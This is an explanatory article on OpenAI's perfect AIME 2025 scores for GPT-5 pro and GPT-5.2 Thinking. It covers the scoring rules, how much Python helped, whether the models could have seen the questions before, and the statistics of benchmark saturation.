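# The perfect AIME 2025 scores reported for GPT-5 pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking

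## What is AIME 2025, and what did OpenAI report?

AIME 2025 is a set of 30 mathematics questions that AI developers use to test language models. The questions come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students in the United States, which ran in two versions in February 2025. Every answer is a whole number, so a computer can mark the test. That made it popular for testing reasoning models, which are language models that work through many intermediate steps before answering.

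OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reported scores of 100% for GPT-5 pro in August 2025 and for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. GPT-5 pro could write and run Python code as it worked, while GPT-5.2 Thinking had no tools.

### The exam

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the AIME as a middle stage in choosing the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Students first take a larger contest, the AMC 10 or the AMC 12. The MAA invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the AMC 10 and at least the top 5% on the AMC 12 to the AIME. The best of those students go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) or its junior version.

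In 2025 the AIME had 15 questions and lasted three hours, and each answer was an integer from 000 to 999. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. A random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination* calls guessing almost futile. The questions get progressively harder. An information page for entrants, *American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME)*, says that pre-calculus methods are enough for every problem and that the rules prohibit calculators. The difficulty lies in finding the right idea and carrying it out without mistakes.

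The first question of the 2025 AIME I, an easy example, asks for the sum of all integer bases *b* greater than 9 in which "17" divides "97". In base *b* those numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. Nine times the first, minus the second, is 56, so *b* + 7 must divide 56. Since *b* is greater than 9, *b* + 7 must be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49, and the answer is 070.

An AIME score, for a person or a model, counts only correct final answers. A student who proves that 21 and 49 are the only bases gets the same point as one who finds them by trial and assumes there are no others. At the next stage, the USAMO, contestants have to write full proofs for six problems, with nine hours spread over two days.

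Students who have already done very well on the AMC still find the AIME hard. Vals AI's *AIME*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, gives the historical median as between 4 and 6 correct answers out of 15, or 27% to 40%.

The MAA sets two papers a year because some students cannot make the main date. In 2025 the AIME I took place on 6 February and the AIME II on 12 February. A student may sit only one of them, and the MAA disqualifies anyone who takes both. So the 30-question test on which AI models compete is one that no student may sit, and the human median above is for half of it. (The format is also about to change. Samantha Cheng (2026), writing for the test-preparation company Achievable, reports that the 2027 exam will run once, in two 90-minute parts.)

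### From two papers to one benchmark

To use the exam as a benchmark, a tester needs a prompt, a way to find the answer in the model's output, and a scoring rule. Vals AI has published its procedure, which is typical, although it pools the 2024 and 2025 exams. The tester sends the model one question at a time and instructs it to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. A program then extracts the contents of the box and compares them with the official answer. Vals AI omits the few diagrams because the text of those questions contains all the information needed to solve them.

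A model can solve a problem and still lose the point if it doesn't put its answer in a box. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports changing the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to make this requirement clear.

The counting rule matters more. Language models usually pick their words with an element of chance, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Testers deal with this in several ways:

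- **Pass@1** is the share of questions that the model answers correctly on a single attempt, usually averaged over several runs. Vals AI ran each model eight times on each year's questions, and gave the small size of the test as its reason.
- **Consensus@k** takes *k* attempts at each question and marks only the most common answer. If a model gets a question right on six attempts out of ten, that question contributes 0.6 to its pass@1 average but a full point under consensus@10.
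- **Pass@k** gives the point if any one of *k* attempts is right. It is the most generous of the three, since it does not ask the model to know which of its answers to trust.

Scores under these rules can differ widely. *Jupiter* (2025), a paper on a data-analysis system, reports a test of a small model on AIME 2025. Voting among the candidate answers gave a score of 13.3% (4 of 30 questions), while at least one candidate was correct on 26.7% (8 of 30). Anyone comparing two AIME scores needs to know which rule produced each.

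### The August 2025 report

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported in its text that GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools, and showed in a chart that GPT-5 pro achieved a perfect score with Python. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* also reported a score of 100% for GPT-5 pro "when using Python to answer the questions".

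*GPT-5 Benchmarks*, a blog post from Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, also reports 100% for GPT-5 pro with Python. However, it gives 99.6% as the score for GPT-5 *without* Python, while OpenAI reports 94.6% in both its announcement and the results table of *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Most likely, 99.6% is the score for GPT-5 with Python and Vellum misread the label.

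OpenAI ran all the models at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. It described "high" as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. In a footnote, OpenAI warned readers not to directly compare scores achieved with tools to those achieved without them.

In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5 covered a fast model for easy requests, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. GPT-5 pro is a version of the reasoning model that uses more computation for each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, attributes this to parallel test-time compute, which means running several lines of reasoning at once and combining them into one answer. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, as in consensus@k, but OpenAI's announcement did not describe the method it used.

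A single attempt by GPT-5 pro is hard to compare with one by GPT-5, because one GPT-5 pro answer may draw on many lines of reasoning, while a GPT-5 answer draws on one. The prices give a rough sense of the difference. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at launch, and by December OpenAI charged $120 for GPT-5 pro. VentureBeat reported that in August GPT-5 pro was available only in ChatGPT, on the $200-a-month plan, and not through the API, which lets other people's software call a model. That made it awkward for outsiders to run an automated test.

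### The December 2025 report

Four months later, in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (11 December 2025), OpenAI reported a score of 100.0%, this time without tools, for both GPT-5.2 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. It reported 94.0% for the previous version, GPT-5.1 Thinking.

OpenAI ran each model at the highest reasoning effort available in its API, which was "high" for GPT-5.1 and "xhigh", a level introduced with GPT-5.2, for the two GPT-5.2 models. The six-point gain therefore reflects both a better model and longer reasoning, and the announcement gives no GPT-5.2 score at "high" that would separate the two effects. OpenAI also noted that it ran the benchmarks in a research environment, whose output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's in some cases.

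| Announcement | Model | Tools | Reasoning effort | Score | Average correct out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 pro | Python | high | 100% | 30 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | none | high | 94.6% | 28.4 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | none | xhigh | 100.0% | 30 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | none | xhigh | 100.0% | 30 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | none | high | 94.0% | 28.2 |

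### The arithmetic of the scores

Each question on a 30-question test is worth 3.33 percentage points, so the highest possible scores from a single run are 100%, 96.7%, 93.3% and 90.0%. The testing company LayerLens lists 96.7% for GPT-5 in *GPT-5 on AIME 2025*, which is 29 correct answers out of 30. OpenAI's 94.6% and 94.0% would require 28.38 and 28.2 correct answers, so they must be averages over several runs. The same is true of all seven AIME scores in OpenAI's table for developers.

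The decimals also imply a minimum number of runs. Over *n* complete runs, a model gives 30*n* answers, so its score is a whole number divided by 30*n*. The smallest *n* that can produce 94.6% after rounding is eight, with 227 correct answers out of 240. For 94.0% it is five, with 141 out of 150. The actual numbers of runs could be much higher. The 0.6-point difference between the two older models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, is only about a fifth of a question per run, or slightly less.

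A perfect score doesn't show whether it came from one run, an average of fifty, or a vote, because 100% is possible for all three. These would be quite different achievements. A model whose true average was GPT-5's 94.6% would produce a perfect run about 19% of the time if it had the same 5.4% chance of missing every question. If all its misses fell on two hard questions, each of which it solved on 19% of attempts, its average would be the same, but it would produce a perfect run only about 4% of the time. One perfect run is therefore only moderate evidence that a model is better than GPT-5. Eight in a row would be overwhelming evidence, because even if each run had a 19% chance of being perfect, the chance of eight would be below one in half a million.

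There is some reason to believe the stronger version for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its score is in the same table row as GPT-5.1's 94.0%, which has to be an average of at least five runs, and it would be odd for OpenAI to average one model's runs and not the other's. If OpenAI treated them alike, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave at least 150 answers. The score is also printed to one decimal place, so with 66 runs or fewer, a single wrong answer would have lowered it to 99.9% or less, and 100.0% would mean every answer was right. The case for GPT-5 pro is weaker. The 94.6% reported alongside its score is also an average, but GPT-5 pro is much more expensive to run, and OpenAI may have tested it fewer times.

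All of this is inference, because neither announcement gives the number of runs, which would show how much luck could have contributed to a perfect score. OpenAI also didn't name the counting rule or publish the prompt or the transcripts of the models' answers alongside the scores. The transcripts would let a mathematician see whether a model had solved a problem soundly or had guessed a pattern that happened to hold. The exam's marking doesn't distinguish between the two for students either.

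## How did scores reach 100%, and how much did Python help?

Scores rose to 100% in two series, one for models without tools and one for models with Python. The scores with Python were close to 100% by April 2025, two months after the exam. The scores without tools didn't get that high until December.

### Scores without tools

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), computer scientists at ETH Zurich and at INSAIT in Sofia, kept a good independent record of the series without tools. Their project, *MathArena*, tests models on new mathematics competitions. Each model answers every question four times, and its score is the average. The researchers allowed code only on Project Euler, a collection of programming puzzles, and not on AIME. A program reads the answers and a language model checks its work. When the two disagree, a person reviews the answer, because a few misreadings could change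 the ranking on such a small test.

The table sets their results beside OpenAI's own, roughly in order of release.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Balunović and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | n/a | 11.7% | – |
| o1 | medium | 81.7% | – |
| o3-mini | high | 86.7% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | n/a | – | 46.4% |
| o3 | high | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| o4-mini | high | 91.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | high | 95.0% | 94.6% |
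| GPT-5.1 Thinking | high | – | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | xhigh | – | 100.0% |

For the three models that appear in both columns, the two scores differ by a point or less. This is a reason to trust OpenAI's no-tools scores in general, but it is not a direct check on GPT-5.2's score.

Most of the gain came between GPT-4o, which gave 14 right answers out of 120, and o1, which gave 98. Later models could add at most 22. Balunović and colleagues put the top 1% of human entrants at 84.4%, so o1 fell just short of them and o3-mini passed them.

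The later steps are small enough for chance to matter. The 95% margin of error is ±3.9 points for GPT-5 and ±4.9 for o4-mini. Based on these runs, GPT-5's true rank could be anywhere from first to ninth. Progress also seemed to stall in autumn 2025. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 95.0% without tools.

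Most of the missing five points came from a few questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted competition problems by difficulty and found that several models scored above 95% at every level from 2 to 5. At level 6, which includes only four AIME problems, the best score was GPT-5's 69%. With four attempts per question, that would be five wrong answers out of 16, and GPT-5 gave only six wrong answers on the whole exam. Yet it solved each level 6 problem at least once. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 lacked reliability more than ability. A later model could therefore reach 100% by solving the same kinds of problems more reliably.

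Older AIME scores don't belong in this series. OpenAI announced o1 and previewed o3 in 2024, before the 2025 exam, so the AIME scores in those announcements are for earlier exams. Scores from different years can't be substituted for each other. With tools, o3 scored 95.2% on AIME 2024 and 98.4% on AIME 2025, according to a chart OpenAI published for its gpt-oss models. Balunović and colleagues also found signs that earlier exposure to the questions had inflated scores on the 2024 exam.

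### How training produced the jump

The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 came from a change in training. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A reasoning model then goes through a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. In outline, the model writes several long attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely.

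This training doesn't require anyone to write out solutions for the model to copy. Over many problems, the model learns to check its results more often and to drop approaches that aren't working. AIME-style questions suit both training and benchmarking because their answers are whole numbers, which a program can mark.

The Chinese company DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model but gave R1 much more reinforcement learning on reasoning, so comparing their scores gives a fairly clean measure of the effect of that training. In Balunović and colleagues' tests, V3 scored 25.0% and R1 scored 70.0%. DeepSeek also trained much smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 20.0%, higher than GPT-4o.

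Non-reasoning models also improved. OpenAI reported 46.4% for GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 50.0%. But none of the non-reasoning models in these results came close to o1.

When OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and o4-mini, it reported that it had increased both training computation and reasoning at answer time another tenfold since o1, and that performance was still rising with more computing power.

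More reasoning at answer time raises scores substantially by itself. In Balunović and colleagues' results, o3-mini scored 48.3% at low effort, 76.7% at medium and 86.7% at high. o4-mini scored 61.7%, 84.2% and 91.7% at the same settings.

OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 one reasoning effort setting higher than GPT-5.1. Going from medium to high effort raised o4-mini's score by 7.5 points, more than the six points GPT-5.2 gained over GPT-5.1 to reach 100%. Extra effort probably adds less this close to the maximum, but it could still explain a good part of the gain.

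### Scores with Python

In the April 2025 announcement, OpenAI reported pass@1 scores of 98.4% for o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini when they could run Python. Under consensus@8, both models scored 100%.

| Date | Model | No tools | With Python | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% | 11.1% to 1.6% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% | 7.3% to 0.5% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 91.7% | 98.4% | 8.3% to 1.6% |
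| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | – | 100.0% | – |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 94.6% | 99.6% | 5.4% to 0.4% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 pro | – | 100% | – |

Using Python cut o4-mini's errors by 93% and o3's by 86%. o4-mini went from about two wrong answers per 30-question run without tools to about one every seven runs with Python.

The 99.6% for GPT-5 comes from Wizwand's *Mathematics on AIME Art of Problem Solving 2025 2026 (Score)*, a list of published results that labels it as a score with Python. This supports the suspicion that Vellum put the same number under the wrong heading.

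It also gives a rough idea of how much Python contributed to GPT-5 pro's perfect score. GPT-5 without tools was 5.4 points short of 100%. Adding Python raised the score by 5.0 points, and the extra computation in GPT-5 pro added the other 0.4, or about one more correct answer in every eight runs. The split is rough because extra computation might have fixed many of the same mistakes if OpenAI had added it first.

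With tools, even small models came close to 100%. OpenAI reported 97.9% for the larger of its two open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, and 98.7% for the smaller. The smaller model's lead is about a quarter of a question per run, so it is probably noise.

In April, OpenAI wrote that "access to a computer meaningfully reduces the difficulty of the AIME exam" and warned against comparing scores achieved with tools to those of models without them. It gave a similar warning with GPT-5 in August. The warning rules out ranking o4-mini with Python above GPT-5 without it. Comparing the same model with and without Python is more reasonable, because the difference measures how much the tool helps.

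Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* goes further and advises readers to disregard the scores with Python. It argues that the exam's writers designed the problems for people working by hand and never meant them to stay hard for someone who can write code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid for the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control and criticized xAI for reporting scores with Python.

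OpenAI presented the scores as an example of how well its models use tools, which is a real skill. It had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini both how and when to run code. But a score of 99.5% is too close to the maximum to measure that skill well either.

### What code does to a question

How much easier code makes an AIME question depends on the question. The first problem of the AIME I, with the bases in which "17" divides "97", is easy either way. Someone working by hand has to see that *b* + 7 must divide 56. A model with Python can skip that step and try every base up to 999:

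```python
sum(b for b in range(10, 1000) if (9*b + 7) % (b + 7) == 0)
```

The result, 70, is correct. Unlike the argument by hand, which shows that *b* + 7 can't be greater than 56, the code doesn't prove that no larger base works. That doesn't matter on the AIME, because every answer is below 1,000 and adding a base of 1,000 or more would make the sum too large. The search and the answer format together are therefore enough to confirm the answer, without the idea that the question was meant to test.

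The effect is much bigger on Problem 15, the last on the same paper. The answer is the last three digits of the number of ordered triples (*a*, *b*, *c*) of whole numbers from 1 to 3⁶ (729) for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 3⁷ (2,187).

A short program can test all of the about 387 million triples. It finds 885,735 that work, so the answer is 735.

Someone working by hand would start by noting that a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. For the three cubes to add up to a multiple of 9, either all three numbers are multiples of 3, or exactly one is and the other two cubes leave remainders of 1 and 8. The two cases need separate counts, and the first leads to a smaller version of the same problem. Each step is fairly simple, but there are many chances to make a mistake.

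When Epoch AI wrote its evaluation, no model had solved Problem 15 in MathArena's tests. Epoch AI gave the problem to Grok 4 another 100 times and got two correct answers. It judged that the problem was easy to solve with a Python script.

Code is less of a shortcut on Problem 9. This takes the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4, rotates it 60° counterclockwise about the origin, and asks about the point in the fourth quadrant (the lower right) where the old and new curves cross. There is no list of whole numbers to search. A model first has to turn the rotation into an equation, and only then can Python take over the algebra. Combining the equations of the two curves gives

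3*x*⁴ + 2√3*x*³ − 25*x*² − 6√3*x* + 40 = 0.

A numerical solver will find *x* ≈ 1.313 and *y* ≈ −2.275, but the answer is *a* + *b* + *c*, where (*a* − √*b*)/*c* is the exact value of *y*. To find *a*, *b* and *c*, the model has to use a program that does exact algebra or work back from the decimal.

A neater solution needs no computer. The parabola is symmetric about the *y*-axis, so rotating it by 60° gives the same curve as reflecting it in the line *y* = −√3*x*. A point where the parabola meets that line doesn't move in the reflection, so it lies on both the original and rotated parabolas. Putting *y* = −√3*x* into the original equation gives *x*² + √3*x* − 4 = 0. The positive solution gives *y* = (3 − √57)/2, so the answer is 3 + 57 + 2 = 62.

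Epoch AI found that all the leading models reliably solved Problem 9, but did it the long way, through the quartic equation. It said they generally approach such exams like this, and "grind out" a calculation where a strong student would look for a shortcut. Python is good at preventing errors in long calculations, which would explain why it removed so many of them.

### Which result was first?

The o3 and o4-mini models had reported scores of 100% on AIME 2025 under consensus@8 in April 2025, before GPT-5 pro's 100% in August. If o4-mini with Python had a 0.5% chance of missing each question, even a single run would get all 30 right about 86% of the time.

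xAI also got there before GPT-5 pro. Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* reported a score of 100% for Grok 4 Heavy at its launch. That was on 9 July, about a month before the release of GPT-5. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes Grok 4 Heavy as using parallel test-time compute, as GPT-5 pro does.

Grok 4 Heavy almost certainly had Python as well. Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4* lists xAI's reported scores, with "no tool" beside Grok 4's 91.7% but not beside its 98.4% or Grok 4 Heavy's 100.0%. Epoch AI says the tool behind xAI's higher AIME scores was Python. The newsletter The Memo's *Special edition* (2025) describes Grok 4 Heavy as several agents with tools working together on a question.

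So Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5 pro reached 100% with much the same help, and xAI reported its score first. At most, GPT-5 pro was the first OpenAI model reported to score 100% without the tester taking a vote among its answers. That distinction matters little if GPT-5 pro takes a similar vote internally.

GPT-5.2 Thinking has a better claim to being first, because it and GPT-5.2 Pro were the first OpenAI models with a reported 100% without tools. They may have been the first from any company, but LLM Stats' *AIME 2025* leaderboard also lists Kimi K2 Thinking at 100.0%, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that model in November 2025, a month before GPT-5.2. The leaderboard's summary doesn't separate scores with tools from scores without them, so Kimi's 100% may have been achieved with Python. OpenAI didn't claim a first on AIME 2025 in its announcement, although it did claim one for GPT-5.2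 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning.

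## Could the models have seen the questions before?

GPT-5.2 Thinking could have seen the questions. The exam took place in February 2025, and OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.2* lists the model's knowledge cutoff, the date on which its main training data ends, as 31 August 2025. GPT-5's cutoff falls before the exam, so exposure is less likely but still possible.

Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the material that developers use to train or select a model. The AIME is especially vulnerable because a model only has to remember a number of at most three digits for each question.

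### How exposure can happen

The most obvious place the models could have seen the questions is the web. Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I* links to all 15 problems on that exam, with solutions and an answer key. A company that collected web pages after February 2025 would probably have picked these up unless it filtered them out.

Filtering won't catch everything, because a new exam question can closely resemble one posted on a homework forum years earlier. A model could have learned from the older version even if its training data ended before the exam.

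Reinforcement learning can also expose a model to the questions, since past AIME papers are a natural source of practice problems. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training methods, warns that its training problems may overlap with AIME 2024 because some come from a public collection that includes AIME-derived questions. Exposure at this stage could matter more than exposure through a web page, since reinforcement learning directly rewards the model for giving the right answer.

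A company can contaminate a score without training on the questions. Balunović and colleagues count it as contamination when a developer uses benchmark scores to tune a model's settings or choose between versions. Suppose a company had ten equally good versions, each with GPT-5's 94.6% average and equally likely to miss each question. If it ran each version once, it would get at least one perfect score about 88% of the time. Averaging over many runs mostly removes this effect. There is no public evidence that OpenAI chose a version this way.

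### What happened with the 2024 exam

Balunović and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. They used students' results to adjust for a possible difference in difficulty between the two exams. Suppose the cutoff for the top 10% of students was 10 right answers in 2025 and 9 in 2024. A model that got 10 right in 2025 should then get about 9 right on the 2024 exam. If it gets 11, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra two.

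Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this method predicted. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, beat its predicted score by nearly 60%, which the researchers took as a sign of extreme contamination. The gap was much smaller on the HMMT, a contest run by Harvard and MIT students. The researchers thought this was because the HMMT is less prominent, so developers are less likely to train on it.

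The method assumes that an exam harder for students is also harder for models, which is only roughly true. But if that fully explained the gap, a similar gap should have appeared on the HMMT.

Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a newsletter post from the week after the AIME I, found that scores were in line with those on the 2024 exam and said that this eased some worries about contamination. Balunović and colleagues also concluded that reasoning models' performance on older contests carried over well to new ones. However, if the 2025 exam was easier for students, similar scores would mean that the 2024 scores were too high. Contamination seems to have inflated the 2024 scores without accounting for most of them.

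AIME 2025 was the clean exam in this comparison, but only for models finished before it took place. When GPT-5.2 came out, the 2025 questions had been online for ten months, about as long as the 2024 questions had been when Alibaba released QwQ-Preview.

Results from early models limit how much of the perfect scores contamination could explain. OpenAI released o3-mini six days before the AIME I, so it can't have been trained on the exam, yet it scored 86.7%, or 26 questions out of 30. The serious doubt is therefore about the four-question difference between that score and a perfect one.

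### Near-copies of the questions

Some of the questions resembled problems that were already online. The day after the AIME I, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos was surprised to see small models scoring 25% to 50%. He used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for similar problems, and found a version of Problem 1 on the question-and-answer site Quora. It asks in which bases *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, which is the exam question with the first step already done.

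Balunović and colleagues used the same tool on the full exam and listed similar versions of eight of the 30 questions, crediting Papailiopoulos with finding two besides the one for Problem 1. They found a similar version of only one HMMT question. They judged that the eight AIME questions were mostly easier ones and didn't affect the overall results.

The positions of the questions support that judgment. The questions are Problems 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 on the AIME I and Problems 2, 7 and 10 on the AIME II. None is among the last five on either exam, which are usually the hardest. GPT-5 lost most of its points on a few very hard questions, so these near-copies probably explain little of the improvement from its score to 100%.

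A near-copy may also help with only the method, not the answer. Problem 6 on the AIME I describes an isosceles trapezoid with an area of 72 and a circle of radius 3 touching all four sides. It asks for the sum of the squares of the two parallel sides. The version on Wyzant, a tutoring site, has a radius of 10 and an area of 510, and asks for the length of one side. In both questions, the height is the circle's diameter, so the area gives the sum of the parallel sides, and each sloping side is half that sum. The exam question also requires Pythagoras' theorem to reach its answer, 504.

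Students prepare for the AIME by practicing on similar problems, which isn't considered cheating. Papailiopoulos accepted that solving a near-copy could reasonably count as generalization, but he also suspected that reinforcement learning might improve a model's recall of memorized material as well as its mathematical skills.

Another argument against contamination is that non-reasoning models did much worse, even though they were probably trained on many of the same web pages. DeepSeek's V3, for example, scored far below R1, which has the same base model, so near-copies of the questions in the main training data weren't enough for a high score. This doesn't rule out contamination, because R1's extra training could have included similar problems or made it better at recalling old ones.

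### What the knowledge cutoffs show

OpenAI's developer page for GPT-5 gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024, more than four months before the exam. GPT-5 pro is a version of the same reasoning model and probably has the same cutoff, so its main training data is unlikely to include the exam.

The cutoff doesn't rule out every way the exam could have influenced GPT-5's score, though. OpenAI released the model six months after the exam, so it had time to add newer problems during reinforcement learning. Some near-copies of the exam problems were already online before the cutoff, and we can't tell from the date how OpenAI chose between versions of the model.

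GPT-5 pro also had Python, but it seems unlikely that it could have looked up the answers. OpenAI appears to mention web search when a model has it, since its GPT-5.2 results label one test "w/ search, Python" and others only "w/ Python". GPT-5 pro's score can also be explained without memorized answers, because adding Python was enough to bring the standard GPT-5 close to 100%.

GPT-5.2 leaves more room for doubt. Its cutoff came more than six months after the exam, by which time the questions and solutions were easy to find. OpenAI may have filtered them out, but its announcement doesn't describe any check for AIME questions in the training data.

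The timing of the improvement also looks suspicious. If GPT-5.1 kept GPT-5's cutoff, the cutoff moved past the exam date between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, just as the score rose from 94.0% to 100%. But the model and the reasoning effort changed too, and any of the three changes could have produced the gain. Testing for exposure would require giving GPT-5.2 questions written after its cutoff.

The HMMT can't rule out contamination here. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 99.4% on the February 2025 contest, or about one wrong answer in every five or six runs, up from GPT-5.1's 96.3%. This is some evidence of real ability, because the HMMT is harder than the AIME and showed less contamination in the comparison with 2024. But the contest took place in the same month as AIME 2025, so its questions had also been public for half a year by GPT-5.2's cutoff.

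### Is there direct evidence of memorization?

No published test appears to show whether GPT-5 pro or GPT-5.2 Thinking memorized AIME 2025 questions. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't search it for the questions. They have to look for signs of memorization in how a model behaves.

One test is to show a model only the first part of a question. If it can supply the missing words, or give the right answer without them, it has probably seen the question before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tried this on several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Given only the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 20.2% of MATH-500, an older set of 500 problems, but none of AIME 2025, as one would expect from a model released before the exam.

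These tests can also give false alarms, because the end of a question is sometimes easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examined a test that flags a question when the model's continuation is close to the original wording. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the test flagged 31.5% of MATH-500 questions when eight or fewer words were missing, but only 5.5% when at least 25 words were missing.

The same study ran the test on the 60 questions of AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, all of which are newer than that model. The test wrongly flagged four of them, but none when an exact match was required. Anyone who tries this on GPT-5.2 should therefore hide a long stretch of each question and count only exact matches.

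The closest thing to a direct check on GPT-5.2 comes from FrontierMath, a different set of very hard problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the top tier, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those 28 (18%) and ten of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen (50%). If OpenAI had trained on the 28, the opposite pattern would be more likely. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting.

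That is reassuring about how OpenAI treats a private test, but less so about AIME questions, which are all over the web and could get into training data by accident.

### Results on newer exams

AIME 2026 would be a much cleaner test of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, because it was held in February 2026, after both models' cutoffs and two months after GPT-5.2's release. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, after both contests, so it could have seen the questions before, as GPT-5.2 could have with AIME 2025.

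The paper's table of representative models doesn't include GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. OpenAI lists a fixed snapshot of GPT-5.2 from its release day, so anyone could fairly easily run that version on the 2026 questions as long as it stays available.

Scores on the 2026 exam are available for some other models released before it. Wizwand's *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I* lists 93.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, 92.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 90.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-V3.2's score is slightly higher than the 91.7% it got on AIME 2025 in MathArena's tests, while Gemini 3 Pro's is somewhat lower than its reported 95.0% on AIME 2025.

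This is weak evidence. Wizwand's list covers only the AIME I, where each question is worth 6.7 points, and it compiles results from other sources. The two DeepSeek scores may also come from different versions of the model. Still, if these models had relied mainly on memory in 2025, their scores should have fallen much further.

A better-documented result comes from the Putnam, a very hard proof-based contest for university students. The MathArena researchers ran leading models of the time on the December 2025 contest, and the official jury graded the models' solutions. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that a DeepSeek model, using extra software to organize its attempts, scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human entrants. Models from around the time of GPT-5.2 could therefore solve new problems much harder than the AIME's, so GPT-5.2 could quite plausibly score in the high nineties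 on an unseen AIME, though not necessarily 100%.

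## Why was a perfect score taken to mean saturation?

A test is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A score of 100% is the extreme case, since no later model can beat it. But AIME 2025 was nearly saturated before GPT-5.2. Several models were scoring in the mid-nineties, and a gap of three points is about one question.

### The ceiling on a 30-question exam

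Suppose one model has a 99% chance of getting each question right and another has a 99.9% chance. The second makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the difference usually won't show up in a single run of the exam. The first model gets a perfect score 74% of the time and the second 97% of the time, so they tie at 100% in about 72% of comparisons.

A model that sometimes makes mistakes can still get a perfect score. If it has a 98% chance of answering each question correctly, it gets all 30 right about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

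Balunović and colleagues estimate the variance of a score as *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *N* is the sample size. For a perfect score, *p* is 1, so the estimated variance is zero. Taken literally, this would mean that a perfect score has no margin of error, even on a test with one question, so inferring a model's true accuracy from a perfect score takes some care.

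A better approach is to find the highest error rate *e* at which a model would still have at least a 5% chance of a perfect run. That limit is where (1 − *e*)³⁰ = 0.05, which makes *e* about 9.5%. So at 95% confidence, one perfect run is compatible with a model that misses almost three of the 30 questions on average, whereas GPT-5 without tools missed fewer than two.

More runs tighten the limit quickly:

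| Perfect runs in a row | Correct answers | Highest compatible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 1,500 | 0.2% |

The decimals in GPT-5.1's score suggest that OpenAI averaged at least five runs for GPT-5.2 Thinking. If so, GPT-5.2's error rate on these 30 questions was probably no more than 2%.

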